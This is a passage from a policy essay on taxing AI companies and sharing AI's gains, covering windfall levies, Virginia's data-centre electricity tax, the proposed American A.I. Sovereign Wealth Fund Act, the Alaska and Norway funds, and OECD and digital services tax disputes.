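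A milder option is to remove tax advantages for machines over workers. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2020 that US taxes took at least 25% of the return to labour but only about 5% of the return to equipment and software. Companies can also deduct the cost of AI systems immediately but face limits on deductions for training their workers, according to a collection of policy ideas published by Anthropic. In 2018, South Korea cut its tax break for automation equipment by up to two percentage points. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, though it introduced no new tax.

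### Earlier windfall taxes

In 1980 the United States introduced a "windfall profit tax" on crude oil to capture gains from higher oil prices. Despite its name, it taxed part of the price of oil rather than profit. Producers paid 30% to 70% of the difference between each barrel's selling price and a base price set by law, which reduced their incentive to produce more oil. According to a 2006 report by Salvatore Lazzari of the Congressional Research Service, the government expected the tax to raise $393 billion by 1988, but it raised only about $80 billion, mainly because oil prices fell. Companies could also deduct the tax from their taxable income, which reduced the net revenue to about $40 billion. Lazzari estimated that the tax reduced domestic oil production by between 1.2% and 8%. Congress repealed it in 1988.

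In October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices, the EU agreed on two levies. The first took at least 33% of fossil-fuel companies' profits above 120% of their 2018–2021 average, and the European Commission expected it to raise about €25 billion. The second took most of what wind, nuclear and some other power producers earned above €180 per megawatt-hour, and the Commission expected it to raise up to €117 billion. The second levy raised far less than that because electricity prices soon fell below the limit in most of Europe.

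National levies also raised less than expected. Italy expected more than €10 billion from a levy based on companies' VAT returns, but collected less than €3 billion in 2022. Its Constitutional Court later struck down the part of the levy that counted fuel duties as company income. Spain expected about €2 billion a year from a charge on energy companies' sales, but raised about €1.6 billion in 2023.

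The EU's levy on fossil-fuel profits could hardly have reduced output in 2022, because governments agreed on it late in the year. Its effect on later investment is harder to establish. Companies may invest less if they expect another levy whenever they do well, as ExxonMobil argued when it challenged the EU's levy in court. Britain tried to prevent this in its own levy with a deduction that cut the after-tax cost of £100 of new North Sea investment to about £9. Shell said in October 2022 that it had paid nothing under the British levy because it had invested so much. A similar deduction for AI companies would subsidise the building of data centres.

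The EU's formula would raise much more from AI than a windfall clause would. Nvidia's operating income averaged about $62 billion over the four financial years to January 2026 and is now running at $310 billion a year. A 33% levy on income above 120% of that average would take about $78 billion, compared with $1.9 billion under the windfall clause. But the formula would be harsh on young companies. If a developer had lost money in all four years, its baseline would be zero, and its first profits would all count as excess even if they only made up for those losses.

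### Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity

Virginia has the first US tax directly on data centres' electricity use. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use between 1 July 2026 and 1 July 2028. The tax also applies to power they generate themselves, so they cannot avoid it by building their own gas turbines. It covers all data centres except those that mainly provide internet access or communications, so officials do not have to separate AI from other computing.

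Virginia can keep at most $600 million a year from its new electricity consumption tax, according to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026). Data center operators would have to use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year to reach that limit. The research institute EPRI estimates that they used about 34 billion in 2023. Virginia refunds anything above the limit, after administrative costs, in proportion to what each operator paid. If use reached 66 billion kilowatt-hours, refunds would lower the average rate to about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Further growth would put more strain on the grid but bring the state no more money.

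The tax is better understood as a way of raising money than as a correction for harm. It is too small to change behaviour much. An advanced AI chip uses about one kilowatt, including cooling, and rents for $2 to $3 an hour, so the tax adds roughly 0.5% to the cost. The rate is no higher at times of peak demand or in places where the grid is crowded. The revenue goes into the state's general budget, with nothing set aside for households whose bills have risen.

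Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity use was also a political compromise. State senators had wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment, which Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* says costs more than $1.5 billion a year. Governor Abigail Spanberger and some House members opposed this, partly because they feared it would damage Virginia's reputation as a stable place to invest. The state kept the exemption, so it still gives up more than twice what the new tax can raise. Spanberger signed the budget on 30 June, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). The law scheduled the first collection for September 2026, and the tax will end in mid-2028 unless legislators renew it.

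### Anthropic's proposals and their critics

In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals for the United States to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals | New taxes |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all, which could hold shares in AI companies; wage insurance; training; tax credits for keeping workers | None |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits; payments to people who have used them up; rules or incentives to slow displacement | None |
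| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly including a universal basic income | Possibly higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes, taxes on the digital sector, or levies on tokens, compute or AI revenue |

For the worst case, Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" but says it is willing to pay its fair share. In an accompanying essay, Amodei suggests funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. He doesn't specify which companies he means or what the company tax would be levied on. Anthropic would currently owe nothing under a tax on profits but a lot under a levy on AI revenue.

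Waiting for unemployment to rise avoids taxing a young industry for harm that may never occur. But the unemployment rate doesn't count people who stop looking for work or take worse jobs, and Anthropic itself also recommends watching wages and labour's share of income. US unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and 14.8% in April 2020, so the framework's last stage could begin at very different levels depending on which peak is used. New taxes also take time to pass and collect, so a government could pass one in advance that takes effect automatically once labour's share of income falls below a set level.

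Other critics reject taxes on AI use altogether. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, who objects that a usage tax would mostly make foreign models more attractive while creating a system for monitoring how people use AI. Collecting the tax from every seller, foreign or domestic, as many countries do with VAT on digital services, would answer part of this objection, but the tax would still not reach foreign models that people had downloaded.

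Some evidence supports the fear that taxing AI would reduce innovation. Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues found in 2022 that higher state taxes on income and profits reduced patenting in the United States during the 20th century. Part of the effect came from inventors and companies moving to other states, so a national tax would probably do less damage. A tax on AI alone could also push investment into less productive industries, which is a reason to prefer general taxes on consumption or rent. However, general taxes don't make AI companies pay for the particular harm they cause.

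### Passing an AI tax in the US Senate

Most US bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators, because a smaller majority cannot end debate and force a vote. Tax and spending bills can avoid this through budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate to 20 hours, so they can pass with 51 votes, or with 50 and the vice-president's. Faivre and Cen consider this a major advantage of taxes over other ways of governing AI.

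Both chambers must first agree on a budget resolution that allows for such a bill, and the president can still veto it. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. A tax on compute would probably survive such an objection, but a requirement to test models before release would not. A tax that companies could avoid by passing a safety test would be harder to judge.

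In 2025 Republicans tried to use reconciliation to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. They made the ban a condition of federal money for broadband so that it would count as a budget measure. The Senate's adviser on procedure allowed a version of it, but senators then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

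## Public ownership stakes and wealth funds

Like a windfall clause, a cash tax on profits collects nothing from a company that is making losses, even while its owners are getting rich. In October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, although it expected to lose about $5 billion that year. The 21% US tax on corporate profits would have raised nothing. But because share prices reflect expected future profits, a tax of 5% of the company's shares would have given the public an asset worth almost $8 billion.

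If AI companies do make large profits, the government will eventually collect some of them through the corporate profit tax. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) describes the economist Dean Baker's argument that the 21% tax already works like a partnership, because the government takes 21% of a company's profits and lets it deduct its losses later. Baker would replace the tax with a 21% government shareholding. A company can use deductions and foreign subsidiaries to report a small taxable profit while reporting strong results to shareholders. This would be harder if the government received the same return per share as other shareholders.

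Shares usually carry a right to income, through dividends or a sale, and a right to vote on directors and major decisions such as mergers. A government can acquire one without the other. Non-voting shares provide only income, while a "golden share" provides a veto over certain decisions and often no income. In 2025 the US government obtained a golden share in US Steel that lets it block steps such as moving the headquarters abroad.

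### The case for an equity tax

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025) propose a one-time equity tax on companies that own generative AI, payable in shares instead of cash. They argue that it would address four harms: the use of people's work without permission, job losses, discrimination by AI systems, and the concentration of wealth.

The case for a public stake is strongest for wealth and jobs, because the stake would gain value if AI moved income from workers to shareholders. The tax would do less for writers and artists, because a novelist whose books helped train a model would receive the same payment as someone who had never published anything. The effect on discrimination would depend on how the public's representatives voted and whether other shareholders agreed.

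Companies already know how to issue shares, and paying the tax in shares would not use up cash they need for chips. A stake in the parent company would also cover its foreign profits, wherever it booked them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would extend the tax to suppliers that get more than a set percentage of their revenue from AI companies, which could include chip makers such as Nvidia.

They describe three ways to pay:

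- **Matching shares.** The company issues more of every class of share it already has. This is simple, but the public also acquires part of any business unrelated to AI.
- **Shares in a separate AI company.** The owner moves its AI business into a new company and hands over part of that. The public gets only AI, but the owner has more opportunity to manipulate what the new company is worth.
- **A specially designed stake.** The law specifies the rights, such as seats on the board or a share of profits.

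The government could give the shares directly to citizens or put them in a public fund. Direct ownership would be more visible, but millions of small shareholders would have little influence. Many might also sell early, as Russians did with the privatisation vouchers they received in 1992. Bearer-Friend and Polcz want a fund that keeps the shares and borrows against them when it needs cash. They leave the tax rate to politicians, but say they do not envisage a controlling stake.

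### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill based on this proposal. Companies with at least $200 million in yearly sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their equity. Existing companies would owe it 90 days after the bill became law, and others within 90 days of qualifying.

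The text published by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders requires the Treasury to hold half of all shares immediately after the payment, with the same mix of share classes as before. The shares must be new, according to *An End to AI Competition*, a critique by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. A company with 100 million shares would therefore issue another 100 million. A founder who had controlled 60% of the votes would be left with 30%, and the public fund would have 50%.

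A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Besides a chair and vice-chair, the commission would have one member each for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. It would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These aims can conflict, for example when a safer release schedule lowers the shares' value.

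Every year the fund would pay the Treasury 5% of its market value to fund direct payments to Americans and services such as health care, education and housing. The money could not go towards bailing out AI companies.

Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days. Leddy writes in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the AI company could not own shares in the other business, lend to it or share its directors. Ninety days is very little time for this. AT&T had two years to break up the Bell telephone system after agreeing to in 1982, and its local companies were easier to identify than the AI inside a search engine or an office program.

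Under the bill, a company that moved its legal home abroad would still owe the tax if people in the United States still managed it or most of its shareholders stayed the same. Anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI services would have to report the purchase, which would help officials find companies that had not paid. These rules would not stop entrepreneurs from founding new companies abroad.

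The sales threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. If a company worth $5 billion has AI sales of $199 million, another $1 million in sales would cost its owners half the company. They might turn customers away or split the business in two. A rate that rose gradually with sales would reduce this incentive, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention graduated rates as an option.

### How much a fund could pay

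Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million Americans if none of it went to public services. The table compares this with two much smaller stakes, 5% of OpenAI and 5% of all the companies the bill would cover. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), and the covered companies would be worth $14 trillion in total on Sanders's estimate.

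| Public holding | Value | Yearly payout at 5% | Per person | Per person if share prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 | $3 |
| 5% of all covered companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 | $51 |
| 50% of all covered companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 | $510 |

In an Associated Press interview carried by Newsday (2026), Sanders said the public would not lose money even if the AI boom collapsed. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would have no purchase money to lose. But anyone who had come to rely on the payment would lose half of it, and any health programme the fund supported would lose half of that support.

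The fund could smooth its payments by basing them on its average value over five years. After four years at $7 trillion and one at $3.5 trillion, the average would be $6.3 trillion and the payment about $918. Payments at that level would take 9% of the fund's remaining value, so they would still have to fall if prices did not recover.

The fund's source of cash is also unclear. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies don't usually pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years, even if the companies issued no new shares. The fund's value would hold steady if share prices rose about 5.3% a year, but its voting power would keep shrinking.

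The commission could use its votes to demand dividends instead. But private shareholders would receive the same amount per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to get $350 billion. That is more than twice Nvidia's current yearly operating income, and many AI developers have no profits to distribute. Borrowing against the shares would preserve the votes, but the public would owe money if prices collapsed.

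The $7 trillion would come from existing shareholders, who include ordinary savers. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) notes that seven technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A couple with $60,000 in a fund that tracks the index would have about $20,000 in those seven. If the tax halved those shares' value, the couple would lose $10,000 and need almost five years of payments to recover it. The actual loss would be smaller, because the tax would apply only to the companies' AI businesses. People with no savings would gain from the first payment onward.

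### OpenAI's offer and President Trump's position

OpenAI had published its own idea ten weeks earlier in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals it calls "early and exploratory". It suggested a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. The fund could invest in AI companies and in the wider range of businesses that use AI, and distribute the returns to citizens. Governments and AI companies would work out together how to provide the initial money. OpenAI did not propose a size, formula or system of control for the fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes the passage on the fund at length.

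A diversified fund would be less vulnerable than Sanders's to a fall in AI shares. If competition kept AI developers' profits low, the gains from AI would go to the businesses that use it, and the fund would own shares in some of them too.

OpenAI was in early talks with the Trump administration about handing over a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2 July 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% and says the company had discussed the plan with White House officials for more than a year. Sam Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies each give 5%, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

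President Trump has supported public stakes without saying how they would work. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but none exists. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an executive order cannot create one. On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters the government might take stakes in AI companies and make Americans "a partnership in this revolution", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Later that month he said a stake would make Americans rich.

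His administration had already taken stakes in more than 20 companies, including Intel, and in May 2026 it announced $2 billion of investments in nine quantum-computing firms. The government paid for these stakes, whereas Sanders's bill and OpenAI's reported offer would both provide shares for free.

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In mid-August it was still in committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. An AI wealth fund was still only a proposal in late August, when Zuckerman discussed the administration's idea.

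Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) claim in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". Sanders, Trump and Altman all favour some kind of public stake. But Altman and Sanders remained far apart on its size when they met, and a gift of a 5% stake without voting rights is very different from a compulsory transfer of a 50% stake with voting rights.

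Polls about AI in general are a poor guide to public support for either plan. In a 2025 poll by Harvard's Institute of Politics, about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Someone with that worry might want public ownership, stricter rules or neither. Support could also depend on how a question is worded. For example, "Should Americans receive a share of AI profits?" leaves out the shareholders who would pay and the officials who would vote.

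### Alaska and Norway

The Alaska Permanent Fund is the closest precedent for paying cash to everyone. Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a fund whose capital politicians may not spend. The fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 and now holds more than $89 billion. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, about what Sanders promises.

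Payments of this size do not seem to make people stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before 1982 and found no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less while the extra spending created jobs for others. A payment large enough to live on might have a different effect.

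The dividend has also reduced poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that it lifted 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year, or roughly 2% to 3% of the population.

Alaska's politicians have left the fund's protected capital alone but have repeatedly reduced the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022. The state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that legislators could ignore the legal formula for the dividend. Since 2018 the fund has also paid for a large part of the state budget, so dividends now come out of the same money as schools and other services. In 2022, an election year with high oil prices, Alaskans received $3,284. The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever, adjusted for inflation. Under Sanders's bill, Congress could likewise divert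 money from direct payments without touching the federal fund's shares.

Norway's fund makes no direct payments to citizens. It was created by a 1990 law and is now worth well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per Norwegian, according to Zuckerman. The state puts its oil and gas revenue into the fund and is supposed to withdraw only the expected return after inflation. Politicians set this rate at 4% a year in 2001 and lowered it to 3% in 2017, though they may withdraw more in a recession. On a $7 trillion fund, a 3% rule would cut Sanders's payment from $1,020 to about $612 per person.

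Norway's fund also avoids controlling companies. It invests only abroad and may not own more than 10% of a company's voting shares. In 2025 it voted against Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, but the other shareholders approved it. Sanders's commission, with half the shares, could have blocked such a package on its own.

DeHaven argues that the Alaska and Norway funds are poor precedents because those governments invested revenue from resources they already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that companies built AI on humanity's collective knowledge, which he treats as a public resource. Even if that gives the public a moral claim, it doesn't show that the claim is worth half of each company, because chips, engineers and investors' money also contributed.

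Oil revenue also differs from AI shares in practical ways. Norway receives its oil revenue as cash and uses it to buy shares in thousands of companies, so its savings depend less on oil over time. Sanders's fund would start with a single industry and would lose voting power if it diversified. Unlike oil fields, AI researchers can move abroad. But AI shares offer some protection against job losses from AI that oil does not. If AI replaced many workers and wage tax revenue fell, the shares would probably be worth more, so the fund could pay out more when people needed it.

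### The state as owner and regulator

DeHaven's main objection is that the government already buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, and could not stay neutral if it also owned part of them. If a new testing rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment would drop by about $100 per person. Politicians might hesitate to approve the rule, even if it prevented more harm than it cost.

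This conflict already exists to some extent, because the government takes a share of profits through the corporate tax. A yearly cheque would make it far more visible to voters. But the commission would have votes and board seats, so it could learn about a danger early and oppose a risky decision from inside the company. Avi-Yonah warns that this would also make the government easy to blame. If an AI system caused serious harm, voters might ask why the government, as part-owner, had not prevented it.

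Critics also fear political control. When the government took its stake in Intel, newspapers and former officials warned of corruption and government mismanagement. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a law passed by Congress would be more transparent than such deals. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* (2026), they compare the bill's commission to the Federal Reserve. The commission's independence would still depend on how presidents treated it. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed dismissal only for misconduct or neglect.

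A government that mainly wanted money could accept non-voting shares, which would leave officials with less power to abuse, while one that mainly wanted safety could take a golden share. Avi-Yonah prefers the golden share because he thinks the chief advantage of an equity tax is its potential for regulation. A golden share that covered only dangerous releases would give a president fewer ways to interfere than holding half of all votes would, but the public would need another source of income from AI.

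### Constitutional limits on taking shares

The US Constitution lets Congress impose taxes but requires the government to pay fair value when it takes private property for public use. If a court decided that the equity tax was a taking, the government would owe the shareholders compensation roughly equal to the fund's $7 trillion in starting assets.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely partly on *Leonard v. Earle*, a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax on oyster packers. The packers had to give the state a tenth of their empty shells, and the state put these back in the water so that young oysters could grow on them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that issuing new shares doesn't confiscate anyone's existing ones. Shareholders would answer that halving the value of each share has much the same effect as taking half of their shares.

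The most difficult legal question is whether shares are interchangeable enough to count as a tax payment, since courts are more likely to find a taking when the government demands specific property. Publicly traded shares are close to cash, but no court has ruled on the question, and shares in private companies are harder to price. Congress could set the tax in dollars and let companies pay it in shares, but someone would then have to value every private company. Opponents could also argue that the tax is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. A report from the Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, warned of constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026).

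### Effects on investment

A one-time tax cannot undo past investments, but Sanders's bill would also apply to every company that later passed $200 million in AI sales. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into a start-up, with a 25% chance of getting shares worth $800 million and a 75% chance of getting nothing. The expected return is $200 million. If successful companies have to hand over half their equity, the expected return falls to $100 million, which leaves no reward for the risk. With a 5% tax, it would still be $190 million.

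Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that investment would fall and that public representatives might delay some products. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the harms of AI, and think demand for AI shares is strong enough to withstand the tax. People who want AI to develop more slowly may see the delay as a benefit. The American Action Forum objects that the bill would slow innovation. Other critics told The Center Square, a news service, that the bill would drive AI companies abroad and put American firms at a disadvantage.

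Investors would also have to believe that the tax would be levied only once. Sanders called the bill "the best that we could do at the moment", which could lead them to expect more. A lower rate with a constitutional limit on future equity taxes would reassure them more, but the amendment would be far harder to pass than the tax.

### Stakes in return for lighter rules

A voluntary gift of shares raises a different suspicion, that the company expects favourable treatment in return. If OpenAI gives away 5% of its shares, its other shareholders keep 95% of the company, so they gain if that treatment raises the company's value by more than about 5.3%. A promise to delay a strict licensing law could be worth that much. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the voluntary approach corruption, in which companies pay the administration to hold back regulation. Zuckerman thinks a fund may mainly protect AI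 companies from regulation and competition.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI asked for anything in return. The company had political reasons to offer a stake even without a deal, because a popular gift could weaken support for Sanders's much larger tax. A voluntary transfer could also happen sooner than a tax and would avoid a lawsuit over taking property.

The suspicion would be easier to dismiss if Congress set the terms. It could require the same percentage stake from every large developer, publish all agreements and bar the officials who manage the shares from any role in regulation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a law would also benefit companies by protecting them from new demands by each administration. To show the risk of relying on personal relationships with officials, they cite the government order that forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June 2026.

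## Sharing the gains between countries

A national tax or wealth fund pays a country's own residents, but AI can eliminate jobs in countries that own almost none of the industry. Call centres and other outsourced services employ about 1.8 million people in the Philippines and earn roughly $38 billion a year. If foreign clients replaced those workers with AI agents, the savings would go to the clients and their AI suppliers. The Philippine government would lose tax revenue just as more of its people needed help.

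### Where the industry is

The table combines figures from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index with a 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues.

| | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | $4.5 billion in Britain |
| Notable new models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 in Europe |
| Computing power of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

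The investment figures leave out Chinese state funding, and Pilz and colleagues could identify only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. Revenue is even more concentrated. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024, compared with about $44 million for Zhipu, a leading independent Chinese developer. Investors valued Mistral, the best-known European developer, at €11.7 billion in September 2025 and OpenAI at $500 billion a month later. Nvidia's operating income is now running at $310 billion a year, more than the $212 billion that rich governments gave in foreign aid in 2024.

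Ownership is spread a little more widely than the companies are, because foreigners can buy listed shares. Norway's wealth fund owns more than 1% of Nvidia. But poor countries have little money to invest, and Yelizarova warns in *The Missing Institution* that robots could undercut even the lowest wages, leading manufacturers to move production back to rich countries. She cites a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion of it in developing countries other than China. The forecast is old, so it is a weak guide to the amounts.

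### Where countries can tax a profit

Under long-standing rules, a country can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office. Suppose a US AI company has worldwide revenue of €100 billion and a profit of €40 billion. It sells €2 billion of services in a country where it has no staff or buildings. The table compares what that country would collect under four rules.

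| Rule | Calculation | The customers' country collects |
|---|---|---|
| Tax where the company is | No physical presence, so no right to tax | 0 |
| Tax part of the profit where customers are (the OECD's reallocation plan) | A quarter of profit above 10% of revenue is €7.5 billion; the country's 2% share is €150 million, taxed at 25% | €37.5 million |
| Tax sales where customers are (a digital services tax) | 3% of €2 billion | €60 million |
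| Common minimum tax | Tops up low taxes on profit, but doesn't share it by sales | 0 |

If the company made a loss, the reallocation plan would raise nothing, while the digital services tax would still raise €60 million. A tax on sales therefore gives governments dependable revenue but is hard on young companies.

Under the 15% minimum tax, if the company books €10 billion of its profit in a tax haven that charges 5%, there is €1 billion left to collect. The haven can collect it first. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries can divide it according to how many staff and how much property the company has in each. A country where the company has only customers gets nothing. The minimum tax helps poor countries mainly by reducing companies' incentive to move profits out of them.

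### The OECD's plan to reallocate profits

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on both the reallocation plan and the minimum tax. The reallocation plan covered companies with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10% of revenue, according to ICAEW's *Multilateral convention brings pillar one another step closer to implementation* (2023). Chartered Accountants Ireland reports that the OECD forecast the plan would raise up to €32 billion a year, with low- and middle-income countries gaining the most. The OECD made its estimate in dollars, and expected these countries to gain the most relative to the corporate tax they already collected.

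The OECD (2023) published a treaty to carry out the plan, which would also have removed digital services taxes. To take effect, it had to be ratified by at least 30 countries that were home to at least 60% of the companies it covered. The United States had almost half of those companies, so the treaty could not take effect without it. Governments missed their June 2024 deadline for a final text, although only one objected, over a linked plan for pricing routine sales and marketing work, according to International Tax Review's *Amount B reservations holding up pillar one agreement, OECD reveals*. EY's *Pillar One Update from Co-chairs of Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2025) shows that negotiators still had open issues in January 2025. A week later, President Trump declared that the OECD's tax deal had no force in the United States.

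### The minimum tax and the exemption for US companies

The minimum tax got further because each country could adopt it through its own laws. It applies to companies with revenue of at least €750 million. In January 2024, OECD economists estimated that it would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year. Companies filed their first full returns only in mid-2026, so it is too early to compare that estimate with the results.

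On 5 January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt US-based groups from most of the rules, starting with that year's profits. The exemption carried out a June 2025 G7 agreement, which accepted that US law already taxed these companies' profits adequately, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The United States had leverage because Congress had been considering a retaliatory tax on investors from countries whose taxes it judged unfair. Congress dropped the idea after the G7 agreement.

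The US minimum tax on foreign profits pools all of a company's foreign income, so high taxes in Germany can make up for almost none in a haven. The OECD's version is stricter on this important point because it checks each country separately. Despite the exemption, a country can still impose its own top-up tax on profits that a US company books within its borders, as Mondaq explains. The OECD says the arrangement protects developing countries' right to be the first to tax income earned there, according to MSCI's *OECD Reaches Agreement On Global Minimum Tax Arrangement* (2026).

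Critics disagree about how much damage the exemption does. In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges consider it flawed but better than abandoning the minimum tax. RegFollower reports that others expect billions in lost revenue and think the momentum has moved to the United Nations. Governments at the UN are negotiating a tax convention with a separate agreement on cross-border services, which could include AI. The United States walked out of those talks in February 2025.

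### Digital services taxes and US retaliation

Several governments taxed large technology companies' sales without waiting for the OECD. *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026), by the technology lobby group CCIA, gives the revenue from these taxes in five countries.

| Country | Rate | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2% | $1.25 billion |
| France | 3% | $875 million |
| Italy | 3% | $720 million |
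| Spain | 3% | $463 million |
| Austria | 5% | $155 million |

CCIA gives a total of about $3.6 billion, but its figures add up to less than $3.5 billion. Euronews (2026) reports that the Centre for European Policy Studies estimated a 5% tax across the EU could raise €37.5 billion in 2026. That looks optimistic. The four EU countries in the table produce about 40% of the EU's output, and scaling up their revenue to the whole EU at 5% gives only about $9 billion. An EU tax would have to cover many more services to raise €37.5 billion.

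The five taxes cover services such as advertising, online marketplaces and the sale of user data. None explicitly covers paid access to an AI model, so a company is more likely to owe tax on a chatbot supported by advertising than on one sold by subscription. Customers may also bear much of the cost. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank that opposes these taxes, notes that Amazon and Google passed on the British tax, and cites research by Dominika Langenmayr and Rohit Reddy Muddasani that found the cost falls mostly on European consumers. If so, a digital services tax does little to move profits from US shareholders to the countries where the companies sell. Supporters such as Lacey (2026), in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, answer that technology giants otherwise use international structures to pay very little tax.

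The United States began trade investigations into digital services taxes in 2019, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). India abolished its tax in April 2025. Canada dropped its tax that June, hours before the first payment was due, after Trump broke off trade talks. French legislators scaled back a planned increase to 6% after US warnings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*. The French rate was still 3% in July 2026.

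On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax, even if it had a trade deal with the United States (Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026)). The Supreme Court had struck down his emergency tariffs in February, so it is unclear whether he could carry out the threat quickly. The EU refused to give way (Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026)). All five taxes in the table were still in force in July.

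### What this means for a global AI tax

A treaty that reallocates AI profits would probably need the consent of the United States, which has most of those profits and would lose revenue. The United States has also shown that it will retaliate against countries that act alone. Britain can withstand that pressure to keep a tax worth $1.25 billion a year, but a country that depends on exporting clothes to the United States may not be able to.

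Even a successful tax on customers' spending would send most of the revenue to rich countries, because their people and businesses buy the most AI. Those countries would have to agree to give some of it to poorer ones. From 2006, for example, France and several other countries taxed airline tickets and gave part of the revenue to Unitaid, an agency that improves access to medicines in poor countries. A group of governments could do the same with a sales tax on AI services, collected at the same rate from domestic and foreign sellers. Equal treatment would give the United States less reason to call the tax discriminatory, though it might still object.

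### Routes that need no tax treaty

| Route | Who pays | Who decides | What has been funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide income floor | AI companies, through pledges, shares or taxes | Trustees, under rules nobody has settled | Research and planning, but no payments |
| Windfall clause | Companies that sign | A distributor named in the contract | Nothing, as no company is known to have signed |
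| UN fund for AI capacity | Governments, charities and companies that volunteer | Governments and donors, once they agree on rules | No large pledge is publicly known |
| Free or cheap models | AI companies, which may recover the cost from advertising or other customers | The companies | Services already in wide use |

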